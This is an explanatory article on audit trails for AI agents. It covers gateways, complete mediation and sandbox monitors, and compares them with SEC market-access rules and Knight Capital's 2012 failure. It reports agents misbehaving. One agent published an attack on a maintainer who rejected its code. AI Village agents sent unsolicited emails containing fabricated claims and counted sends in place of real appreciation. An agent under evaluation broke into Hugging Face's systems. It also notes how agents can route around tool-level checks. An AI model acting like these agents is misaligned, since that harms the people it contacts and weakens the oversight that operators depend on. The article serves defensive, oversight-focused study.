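# Auditability of AI Agent Actions: Routing Actions Through Logged Channels

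## Agents, channels and audit trails

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it take a series of actions with little human intervention. Companies use agents to answer customers, change files, place orders and call other companies' systems. When an action goes wrong or someone disputes it, an investigator has to find out what the agent did, when, at whose request and under what authority. An audit trail is a chronological record kept so that someone else can later establish those facts. Banks, hospitals and stock exchanges kept such trails long before language models existed. Agents are harder to audit because they choose their own steps and many of them can reach the outside world by more than one path.

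### How an agent acts

A language model produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer supplies a list of tools and a description of the inputs that each one takes. When the model picks a tool, it outputs a tool call, a structured request that surrounding software carries out. The call has three main parts, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists as an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. A simplified request to send an email might look like this:

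```
id:    call_017
name:  send_email
input: to:      client's finance desk
       subject: Your outstanding balance
       body:    Dear colleagues, ...
```

The software reads the request, connects to a mail server, sends the message and returns a short result to the model, such as "accepted". The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop. An external channel is any path by which an agent affects people or systems outside its own software, such as email, web services or payment systems.

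This arrangement determines who can record what. Usually the developer's own code runs the tool, and the model's provider receives only the tool's description and the result the code returned. If faulty code returned "accepted" without sending an email, the provider's copy of the exchange would still list the email as sent. For a few tools, including web search and web fetching, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and the developer's application reads the result afterwards.

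### One email, two routes

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) opens with a case in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email revealed confidential information. To fill in some details, suppose that an account manager at a supplier asked the agent to tell a client what it owed, and that the email also quoted the discount the supplier gives to one of the client's rivals.

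Suppose first that the agent has direct access, meaning it holds its own accounts or keys and reaches an external channel with no recorded checkpoint in between. The mailbox password is in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent has a tool for executing commands on that machine. The model issues a tool call to query the customer database and gets several rows back. It writes a short script that logs in to the mail server and sends whatever text is in a draft file, then issues a second tool call to run the script. The mail server accepts the password and passes the message on.

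Some evidence survives. The agent software may have kept a transcript, which is the full record of the run, including its inputs, tool calls, results and written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do). But for the step that sent the message, the transcript contains only a command to run a script, and the message itself was in a file that the agent could have overwritten a minute later. The mail server also logged the account, the recipient and the time, but if three employees and a second agent use the same mailbox, that log doesn't show which user sent the message.

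In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a computer system grants permissions, and therefore as the unit of accountability. They called a principal that several people use a "protection group". Sharing a mailbox password creates a protection group, so an investigator can trace an email to the mailbox but not to the user who sent it.

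OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can host themselves, is a prominent example of a design that invites direct access. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes agents of this type as having network access, stored secrets and the privileges of the surrounding system, all in the same loop that reads untrusted web pages and documents. It counts the log among the exposed parts, since an attacker's text can end up in it and distort it. The paper analyses a design and does not test deployed systems, so it gives no figure for how often this happens.

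In the second version, the password moves to a gateway, which is software that checks tool calls and runs where the agent cannot alter it. To send email, the agent must submit a tool call to the gateway with the recipient and the full text. The gateway identifies the agent and the person it is working for, and compares the request with the supplier's rules, one of which might require human approval for any email containing customer data. It records the request and the decision. Then it either refuses the request or logs in to the mail server and sends the message, adding another entry when the server responds. This is routed access, in which every action passes through a checkpoint that records it and may refuse it.

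The mail server's response is easy to leave out of the log. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing authorisation rules for agents, allows for approved calls that fail. An admitted attempt counts against the agent's quota even if its outcome is unknown. A log that stops at the approval therefore shows only what the gateway permitted, so an investigator still has to find out what reached the client.

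Five parties or pieces of equipment could each hold part of the evidence about the email:

| Record-keeper | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model, tool calls, results returned to the model | The code that ran; whether a returned result was true |
| Agent software | The user's request, the transcript, the start and end of each tool call | What a script did internally; what happened after the message left |
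| Gateway | The caller, the full message, the rule applied, the decision, the mail server's answer | Anything sent by another path; the user's original request, unless the agent software passes it on |
| Network equipment | Times, destinations and volume of traffic | The message, unless the equipment decrypts it; the tool call behind a connection |
| Receiving service (here the mail server) | The account, the message, the recipient, the time | Whether a person or an agent used the account; who asked; who approved |

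No row is sufficient alone, and different organisations often control different rows. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely copy an agent's output into reports and ticketing systems, which strip away the data about how the agent produced it. The gateway's row is the natural place to record the rule and the decision. Under direct access that row is missing, and the remaining four can together show that an email went out but may not show whether anyone had authorised it.

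### What an audit needs

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the ability to determine whether an action complied with the rules and to hold a person or organisation responsible for it. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for its actions to be judged afterwards. Auditing means reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. They argue that accountability is impossible without auditability. Auditability alone is not enough, since a supplier with perfect records could still decline to hold anybody responsible for the discount email.

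An audit trail also differs from a debugging log, although the two may contain many of the same entries. A programmer keeps a debugging log to repair software, is usually its only reader, already trusts it, and can delete it once the fault is gone. An audit trail has to satisfy someone who was not there and who may suspect the people who kept it. Debugging logs tend to lack information that an audit needs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action.

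Live monitoring aims instead to intervene while the agent is running, and it may leave no lasting record. Nian and colleagues cite AgentSpec and AGrail, which check an agent's actions against rules as it works but keep the history only in memory. A system that blocks actions still needs a trail, because somebody may later have to explain why it refused one action and allowed another. A trail does not replace blocking either. Saltzer and Schroeder compared security that relies on recording to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but the owner will find the damage. They noted that computer systems rarely used this approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage, including any internal record of the tampering.

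To work out what a sufficient trail contains, Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an auditor has to deliver. They write it as $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$, where $s$ is the action, $c$ the context in which it took place, $\nu$ a ruling of "comply" or "violate", $r$ the responsible component or chain, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that protects the evidence. Each term corresponds to a question:

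1. What happened?
2. In what context?
3. Did it comply with the rules?
4. Who was responsible?
5. Can the evidence be trusted?

A log entry may not contain enough detail to establish what happened. If the supplier's log records that the agent queried the customer database but omits the query and the rows returned, nobody can tell whether the rival's discount came from the database or the model made it up. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record and the fraction of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action.

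Context matters because the same final email can have different histories. In one of the paper's variants, the agent first tries to send another message, a policy check blocks it, the agent retries with modified text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor who has only the database query and the sent email cannot tell a routine message from a retry that got around a rule. Context also includes information that was no longer in the model's input. In long runs, the agent software condenses older material into summaries, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test suite called ConPACT on which the summarising methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had stated. If the account manager had written "balance only, no pricing" at the start and a summary dropped it, much of the blame would shift from the account manager to whoever built the software, but only a record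 of the summarising step would show that the instruction was lost there.

Nian and colleagues classify compliance with a rule as "comply", "violate" or "undecidable from the record". If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant steps recorded, no one can tell from the log whether the rule was followed, however many events the log contains. A supplier that requires prior approval for emails but logs no approvals therefore can't tell from its log whether any email complied. This result covers only rules that a machine can check. "Emails with customer data need approval" qualifies if the data carry labels. "Do not reveal one client's terms to another" mostly does not, and the discount email breaches both kinds of rule.

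Responsibility for an action follows the delegation chain, which runs from the person who made the request, through one or more agents and tools, to the final action. Defective logs usually record only the last link. If the account manager's agent had handed the task to a second agent, the log might show only the second agent calling the mail tool. Even Aegis, a gateway that several of the paper's authors helped build, records the immediate caller and the session but not the full chain above them.

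The paper grades how far records can be trusted, from those with no protection, through entries that nobody can delete and entries linked by cryptographic fingerprints, to digitally signed entries. Trust also depends on who writes the entry. Shah and Kathrotia assign this task to the surrounding software, which writes to a store that the agent cannot modify, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The model's written reasoning still belongs in the trail, as good evidence of what the model wrote but much weaker evidence of why the email contained a discount.

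The five questions come from an informal argument about what a verdict contains, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof the list is complete. They have not fully audited a deployed system, and all their measurements come from tools they developed themselves. They leave open how much coverage is enough and how to reconcile detailed records with privacy law, which is difficult when the trail holds the full text of emails about customers. These limits do little to weaken the questions as a checklist, but they mean that a system can have some coverage on all five and still not have enough.

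### The checkpoint that is always invoked

The record alone is not enough to calculate what fraction of an agent's actions it contains, because the total includes actions that were never recorded. Nian and colleagues encounter a version of this with the phases of a run, where a gap may mean that a phase never occurred or that nothing recorded it, and they treat it as an open problem. Suppose the client asks whether the agent sent the discount to anyone else. The supplier can produce a log with one email in it, but the log supports the answer "no" only if the agent had no unlogged way to send email.

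Computer security researchers faced the same difficulty half a century ago, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the Air Force, recommended building systems around a "reference monitor", a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user is allowed to do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

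Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write anything outside that area, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The check therefore restricted the user's program but not the software acting on its behalf. The operating system, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to verify as a checkpoint itself. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson specified that the check must apply to every program, including the operating system. A gateway that covers an agent's email tool but not the scripts the agent writes has the same flaw.

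Saltzer and Schroeder called this requirement complete mediation, and the name is still used. The system must check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people are tempted to switch checks off. They noted that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of reusing the results of earlier checks to save time, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. Current designs do reuse them. *AgentBouncer* (2026), for example, intercepts the requests a coding agent's tools make to the operating system and decides on them before they take effect. It stores its decisions for the rest of the run and can extend an approval to everything beneath a given resource. This is sensible, but an audit trail built on such a system would need an entry for each use of a stored approval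 as well as one for the approval itself.

In the email example, the gateway is "always invoked" only if the supplier removes the mailbox password from the agent's machine and stops that machine from connecting to other mail servers. If the agent has a browser, it must not be able to open webmail. Calendar invitations can carry text to a client, so they need a checkpoint too, as does any second agent that takes over part of the task. If one of these paths stays open, every entry in the gateway's log may still be correct, but the log is no longer evidence that nothing else was sent. The gateway's refusals also become less effective, because an agent that is refused there may try another method that works.

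This is why routed access depends on complete mediation more than on any quality of the gateway. Engineers can examine the gateway itself to check that it resists tampering and is small enough to verify. To check that every action passes through it, they have to examine everything around it, including stray passwords and open connections. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, make this point against tool-level defences. Such defences cover only the actions that an agent declares through its tools, and not a script that the agent writes and runs, so complete mediation becomes an assumption about how the system is deployed.

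Their alternative, Kairos, puts the checkpoint around the agent's whole environment. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer, whose only exits are file, network and control channels that the monitor watches. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent writes all become the same file and network operations at that boundary, so the monitor can keep a complete record of the agent's effects. This adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Recording is also separate from judgement. A language model may decide the doubtful cases, but even if an attacker fools it, every effect still has to cross the monitor. The boundary record lists each event's channel, direction, operation, target and some content, but not which tool call produced it. An auditor of the discount email would want the boundary record to establish that there was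 only one such email, the tool gateway's record to establish what the agent was asked to do, and a way to match the two.

Even a boundary of this kind assumes that the monitored channels are the only ones, as Hempel and colleagues state. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged side channels among the problems their own design leaves open. Tools that run on the model provider's servers may create one such gap. Kairos treats traffic between the agent and its model provider as internal. When Anthropic runs a web fetch on its own servers, the request to the outside site never crosses the operator's boundary, so the operator has to rely on Anthropic's report of what ran.

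## Two agents that contacted strangers, one recorded and one not

Two incidents show how much an investigation depends on who kept a record. On 25 December 2025, an agent emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his life's work. On 11 February 2026, another agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Both agents had their own accounts and could send or publish without anyone's approval. Within a day of the email, an outsider had reconstructed minute by minute how the agent came to send it. It is still unknown whether a person ordered the attack on Shambaugh.

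### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent went by MJ Rathbun and had an account on GitHub, where programmers publish code and propose changes to each other's projects. It proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, in response to a task the project had set aside for newcomers. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the proposal was clearly machine-generated and noticed that the account's profile had the kind of crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

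In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the affair, Shambaugh explained that no central body could switch such an agent off, because OpenClaw agents run on people's own computers with a mix of commercial and open models. In theory whoever deployed the agent was responsible for it, but nobody knew who that was. The next day he reported that no owner had come forward and the agent was still active on GitHub. He asked readers to help analyse its activity.

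A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent Shambaugh a way to collect the account's public actions. Shambaugh extended the data and found activity at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack went up 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, which also included the code proposal and a later apology. He took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is weaker evidence about who decided on the attack, since a person could have typed one instruction at any point. He also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so he thought the plot mainly reflected when American users were online.

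Shambaugh asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and to prove ownership by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test can show who controls an account that day, but not what the operator and agent wrote to each other a week earlier. For that he wanted the history of SOUL.md, the file that describes an OpenClaw agent's character. The agent reads this file at the start of each session and can rewrite it.

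Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's fourth post, the operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect the people the agent wrote to. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

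By this account, supervision was minimal. The operator had told the agent to keep a blog about its work, which they could read instead of receiving messages, so their main view of the agent's conduct was its own description. When the agent mentioned a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After complaints about the attack came in, they told it to act more professionally. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand, but one line of the statement, between two denials, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, but only the operator's messages to the agent could confirm that.

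The public evidence supports some of these claims much better than others:

| Claim | Support apart from the operator's statement |
|---|---|
| The account proposed the code, then published the attack and an apology | GitHub's public record, with times |
| Software wrote the posts | Two long posts in quick succession, factual errors, a machine-like style, activity through the night |
| The person who came forward controls the agent | The statement appeared on the agent's own blog |
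| Nobody ordered or read the attack in advance | Comments by the agent, from an account that the operator could presumably use |
| The SOUL.md file that the operator released is genuine | A post by the agent with the same text minus the last lines, on a blog that the operator could edit |
| Several providers supplied the models | Nothing public |

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he noted that the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering style and curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts had straight apostrophes, which suggests two different writers. He also thought a troll would have attacked more than once and wouldn't have apologised. But the operator could have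 sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, had an interest in playing down their role, and might have made up the SOUL.md file. Shambaugh wrote that "we do not have activity logs" beyond GitHub.

Even the 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative character into SOUL.md, which includes the lines "Don't stand down" and "Your a scientific programming God!", or the agent may have drifted into that character by making its own edits to the file. The operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared. A trustworthy version history of the file would help greatly in settling which happened, and the answer directly affects how much blame the operator deserves.

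Shambaugh asked the operator to shut down the agent and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The agent then went quiet. The case's entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown and does not identify the operator or the underlying model.

### The email to Rob Pike

The email to Pike came from the AI Village, a project of Sage, a US charity. Language models from several companies each get a computer, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat, and visitors to the project's website can replay what the models did. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on that website, reproduces the message of 22 December in which Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told ten agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient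 confirmed that they appreciated it.

In practice, the agents counted the emails they sent. On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you notes to software developers and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24. AI Digest puts the total for the week in the hundreds. The agents devised a procedure to prove that each message had been sent, but they rarely received confirmation that a recipient had welcomed one.

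Pike posted the email he received online with a furious comment. He knew at once where it had come from, because the email named the model and the project, gave the project's web address and warned that Sage publishes all conversations with its agents. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) investigated how the email came to be sent. He couldn't easily find it in the replay pages, but he noticed that the site loaded what looked like full transcripts in the background. He saved everything the site loaded and had a coding agent search the files for Pike's name and put the relevant entries in order.

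The resulting timeline covers six minutes. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It had typed the subject line by 18:39 and the body by 18:42. At 18:43 it reported that it had clicked "Send" and that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. After adjusting for time zones, that time matches to the minute the one shown in the screenshot from Pike's inbox, which Sage did not control. The agent then listed candidates for its next email, including Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

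The raw entries were more useful than Sage's narrative of the week, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and which warns of possible inaccuracies. The narrative has an agent finding a complaint from Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 18:10 on 25 December. That was before Claude Opus 4.5 emailed him, at 18:28 that day according to the transcript that Willison extracted. Another agent may have written to him earlier, but the narrative also quotes an agent as saying that the complaint vindicated Binksmith's "new policy", which he announced on 26 December. The narrative most likely has the wrong day, an error anyone can catch because the underlying record is public.

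The record shows what the agent did, when, and on whose instructions, but it couldn't show a breach of Sage's rules, because Sage had not yet told the agents to leave strangers alone. Binksmith wrote in reply to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that the team had not "really grappled" with the question. On 26 December Sage told the agents to send no more unsolicited emails, and half an hour later it also ruled out proposals and comments on GitHub. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the instructions when the agents began writing to organisations.

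That had happened in the autumn, and Sage knew about it. Tekofsky recounts in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails while working on a poverty project and a computer game. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had sent the rest to addresses that did not exist. Most of the messages contained fabricated claims, such as partnerships with charities. Sage published its findings on 21 November, five weeks before the email to Pike. It had a complete record and had analysed it, yet the agents kept their mailboxes and no person had to approve what they sent. Willison thought the analysis dwelt on the agents' mistakes and missed the real problem, which was that they could write to strangers without human review.

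Sage later added such a review. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a tool that an agent must use to request approval before it contacts a person or posts on a site meant for people. The agent states the recipient and the content, and Sage approves the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. The tool makes the audit trail more useful by adding the decision of a human who saw the text in advance. But it does not control the mailbox. If Sage refuses a request, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead, but nothing in the description suggests that the agent would be unable to. This is hard to fix because, as Willison had recognized, an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere even if Sage took its Google account away.

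### What direct access removes

Neither agent's messages had to pass a check that could block them. The AI Village did have the other part of routed access, recording, because every click and keystroke goes through Sage's server. The project also publishes the agents' actions and written reasoning. MJ Rathbun's operator may have had a transcript too, but nobody else could make them produce it, or verify it if they did.

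The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because Sage wanted people to watch its agents and MJ Rathbun's operator wanted to stay anonymous. An honest operator can keep and publish good records under direct access, and a dishonest operator who runs their own gateway can delete its log. But direct access leaves record-keeping entirely to the operator's goodwill. GitHub accepted MJ Rathbun's posts under a name the operator had picked, without signed proof of who had authorised the agent, and nothing required the operator to keep records.

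*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence in such cases is split between two parties. The affected party sees the harmful action and the account it came from. The company that hosts the model has logs that tie each exchange to a paying customer, but it does not see what the agent does in the outside world. Neither party alone can link the action to the customer. In MJ Rathbun's case, the operator's messages to the agent must have reached whichever model was running at the time, so the logs of one or more providers may well contain the answer to Shambaugh's main question. He did not know which providers to ask, and they had no reason to search.

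This gave the operator, who had the most to lose from the evidence, nearly complete control of it. Shambaugh could examine apostrophes and posting times, but he depended on the operator to learn the agent's instructions, which models it used and what SOUL.md contained. The operator may well have told the truth, but had no way to prove it, because any file they released could have been edited first.

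Shambaugh also had to raise the alarm. The operator said they had not read the post before it went up and heard about the reaction from the agent. The AI Village did only a little better, since it changed its policy in response to complaints from recipients, not because anyone had read the transcripts. A record shortens an investigation once someone has asked for one, but for both agents it took complaints from strangers to prompt that request.

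Chocron and colleagues caution that none of this is unique to agents. Human attackers leave the same scattered traces, and investigators with legal powers can usually follow them through platform records, payment trails and network logs. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, while one operator can run many agents at once. Even capable organisations struggle to connect the evidence. In 2026, an agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

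### Recovering evidence without the operator's logs

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves while an agent is still active. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive string where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. It then asks the model's host to search a narrow window of its logs for that string. A match identifies the session and the customer account. In their tests, this worked almost perfectly when the operator did not try to evade it. Rewriting incoming text would destroy a simple code, so for hostile operators they use properties that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call.

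MJ Rathbun stayed active on GitHub for days after the attack and answered comments there, so a planted code could plausibly have reached a provider's logs. But because the operator switched providers, the authorities would have had to ask several companies, each with only part of the history. The method also works only if the host kept its logs, and it does not cover models that operators run on their own machines.

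A harder case is a document written by several agents after their names have been removed and the logs lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called implicit execution tracing, which is meant to show which agent wrote each passage.

The method hides a faint statistical signature in each agent's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and scores every possible next token before picking one. Each agent's secret key defines a pattern of small increases and decreases in those scores. Before applying the pattern, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding text, so that the agent does not overuse the same few words. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics, the signature did not significantly change the share of correct answers.

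An auditor later needs the text and a registry of the keys. For the token at position $j$, the auditor calculates a value $x_j(a)$, which measures how well that token fits the pattern of agent $a$. One token reveals next to nothing, so the method averages over a window of $w$ tokens that starts at position $t$:

$$\text{average fit of agent } a = \frac{x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + \cdots + x_{t+w-1}(a)}{w}$$

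If agent $a$ wrote the passage, the small increases add up and the average is positive. For any other agent, the values tend to cancel out and the average stays near zero. The experiments used windows of 64 tokens. As the window slides along the text, the program tracks the gap between the best-fitting agent and the runner-up, marks a boundary where that gap shifts, and assigns each segment to its best-fitting agent.

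The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in teams of four, five or six agents. The teams had three layouts: a chain in which each agent passes work to the next, a star with one agent at the centre, and a tree. Each of the nine combinations of size and layout had 484 samples. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two commercial language models that had to guess from the text alone which agent wrote each token got less than a third right. Two existing signature methods, with a separate key for each agent, reached 74.4% to 84.2%. The new method beat the better of them by about two to seven percentage points, and was far better than both at recovering the order in which agents had taken over from one another.

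The figures are much lower in a separate experiment on identifying which agent caused a failure. It used transcripts in which experts had marked the agent at fault and the decisive mistake. With the transcripts intact, a language model named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it went through the text. After the researchers removed all the agents' names, it named the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases with tracing and 0% to 4.17% without it. The low baseline is unsurprising, since every agent in the stripped transcripts had the same label. Finding the decisive step was harder, with success rates between 4% and 15%.

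Identifying who wrote a sentence therefore doesn't establish who was at fault. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues cite these results as evidence that accountability can survive the loss of logs, but they say recovery is no substitute for good logging. Recovery cannot determine whether an action complied with a rule or repair a record that someone has altered.

Implicit execution tracing also has to be set up before the text is written, because the signature cannot be added afterward. Someone has to give every agent a key, build the signature into the software that picks the tokens, and keep a registry linking keys to agents. An operator who rents a model usually cannot change how it picks tokens, so the provider would have to take part. The method assumes honest participants and was not tested against anyone trying to remove or forge a signature. Even ordinary editing weakens it.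 Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. MJ Rathbun's post was long enough to carry a signature, but its operator had deliberately spread the agent's work over several providers and would have had little reason to register a key with any of them.

Many of an agent's actions contain hardly any text to mark. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes marking an agent's pattern of behaviour instead, points out that logs store tool calls and their inputs, and that most of the original tokens are lost in the conversion. Often only one tool fits the situation, so pushing the model towards a different choice would spoil the task. The six paragraphs that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Pike might have kept a signature, but the click on "Send" could not have carried one. The evidence for the click comes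 from Sage's transcript and the sending and receiving mail systems.

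## Trading algorithms and the ban on unfiltered market access

Securities regulators faced a similar problem with trading programs. By 2009, many programs on US exchanges were sending orders that no broker had checked, and in November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) banned the practice. A trading program is much simpler than a language model, but like an AI agent, it acts on its own, faster than a person can follow, and affects people who never chose to deal with it. Securities markets have had more than a decade of experience with a compulsory checkpoint, and the United States has built an audit trail that covers all its stock and options exchanges.

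### Trading under a broker's name

US law reserves exchange membership for registered broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) and people associated with them. Everyone else must trade through a member. Each member sends its orders under a market participant identifier, a code the exchange uses to identify whose order it is. As trading became faster, brokers began to let hedge funds, banks and other customers send orders from their own programs under the broker's identifier.

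The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which adopted the ban, distinguishes these arrangements by the path an order takes. With "direct market access", an order passes through the broker's systems before it reaches the exchange, while with "sponsored access" it bypasses them. Traders call access "unfiltered" or "naked" when nobody checks the orders on the way. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated in 2009 that naked access made up 38% of US stock trading volume, while the brokerage Lime cited estimates from 10% to 38%.

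Under naked access, the broker remained legally responsible for every order sent under its code, but it might not know that an order existed and had no way to stop it. Some brokers took the customer's word that it had its own controls. When the SEC (2010) announced the ban, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to handing the car keys to a friend who has no licence and letting him drive alone. Orders were still easier to attribute than MJ Rathbun's actions, because every order carried the code of a registered firm that had to answer for it.

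Errors were already common. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm briefly pushed Google's shares down by as much as 93%. A year later, Southwest Securities reported a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The ban is part of Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It requires a broker with access to an exchange to maintain controls that are reasonably designed to:

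- block orders that would take a customer over its credit limit, or the broker over its own capital limit
- block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones
- block orders that break a rule which applies before entry, or that involve securities the customer may not trade
- keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each completed trade

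The first three have to work before an order reaches the market, which rules out naked access. The broker must also have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, so a hedge fund cannot run or loosen its own limits. As a narrow exception, the broker may assign particular checks to another registered broker that is closer to the final customer and can apply them more effectively.

The rule also requires the broker to keep a written description of these controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year and document the review. An examiner can therefore compare what the firm said it checked with what it did check. The broker's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

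Brokers and their customers had reasons to prefer unfiltered access. The SEC acknowledged that bypassing the broker's systems could make trading faster, keep a customer's strategy confidential and reduce costs. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the aim of the rule, though several asked for changes. The SEC's answer on speed was that a check made after the trade comes too late. Its example was a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and runs for two minutes before anyone notices:

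$$1{,}000 \times 120 \times 300 \times \$20 = \$720 \text{ million}$$

The objection about delay and cost was partly about competition, since a broker that added checks risked losing impatient customers to one that did not. A single rule for every broker weakens that objection. The SEC gave uniform standards as a reason for the rule, because they leave firms less room to shop for the loosest regime. Nasdaq had obtained approval for its own access rule in January 2010 and then delayed its start.

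The proposed rule did not cover orders from non-broker subscribers to alternative trading systems, which match buyers and sellers without being exchanges. Nine letters discussed this gap, and none defended leaving it open. The SEC responded by requiring the broker that operates such a system to check those orders itself, which applies the principle of complete mediation to a market.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

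Knight Capital was a brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its main systems, SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into "child" orders for different trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces how old code in SMARS cost the firm more than $460 million.

Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, and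 a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when SMARS began to process pre-market orders. Before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

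After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's software had recorded these parent orders as complete but did not send that information to SMARS. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

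In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so some other investors bought or sold at distorted prices.

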